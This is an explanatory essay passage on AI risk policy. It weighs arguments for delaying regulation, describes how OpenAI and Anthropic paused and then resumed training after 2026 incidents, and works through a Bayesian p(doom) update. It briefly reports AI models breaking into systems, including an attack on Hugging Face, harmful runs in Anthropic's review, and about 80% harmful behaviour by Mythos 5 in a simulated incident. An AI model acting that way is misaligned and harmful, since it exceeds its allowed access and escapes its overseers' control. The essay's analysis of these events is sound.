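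Slow progress isn't necessarily a failure. The US vice-president, JD Vance, argued in 2025 that "excessive regulation" could stifle a growing industry, and BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that he wanted "pro-growth AI policies" to come before safety. A stronger argument for patience is that early rules may fit outdated systems and can protect large companies that can afford the paperwork. The European Commission proposed its delay partly because the technical standards companies needed for compliance were late. Someone who puts the risk of extinction near zero, or expects smaller accidents to give plenty of warning, could reasonably prefer to wait.

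The argument is strongest for harms that people can repair, such as unfair hiring software. It is weaker for a permanent disaster, especially if a new regulator would need 18 months to begin work. Waiting for warnings also works only if people act on them, and OpenAI's staff saw the first signs of trouble about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

Afterwards, OpenAI paused an important stage of training on its newest models, and in late August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold, at what it calls "significant cost". Anthropic paused some tests and higher-risk training. These pauses count against the simplest race models, in which a company never slows down on its own. But both companies soon resumed much of the work, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was then preparing, was in use by the end of September. Companies have shown that they will accept temporary delays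 after an accident, but they have not yet shown that they will accept a lasting limit that might let a rival overtake them.

### From evidence to a probability

The incidents don't give a rate that can be applied to future systems. Anthropic's July review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but the rate for Mythos 5 in the simulated incident was about 80%. The rates differ because most of the original runs gave the model no comparable opportunity. Nobody knows how often future systems will have such an opportunity. There is also no measured rate at which break-ins lead to an irreversible loss of control, because none of these incidents came close to one.

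The incidents can still change a p(doom) that someone already has. Suppose a person starts at 10%. She thinks break-ins like these had a 90% chance of happening by now if the world is heading for disaster, and a 60% chance if it isn't (both figures are invented). Her new estimate is:

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 14%

Someone who starts at 1% and agrees with her about the 90% and the 60% ends up at 1.5%. The evidence raises both estimates by almost half, but one is still about ten times the other. If they had thought the break-ins equally likely in both cases, neither estimate would have changed.

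Laws and declarations are even harder to convert into probabilities. A bill that has not passed by December may pass in March, and a treaty could be signed and then ignored. A treaty's effect on the risk would also depend on how much safer careful development is, the technical question Nadia and Omar disagree on.

People can disagree about whether the evidence is reassuring or alarming. The person who gave the 17.42% estimate found grounds for hope in the accidents of 2026, but one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".
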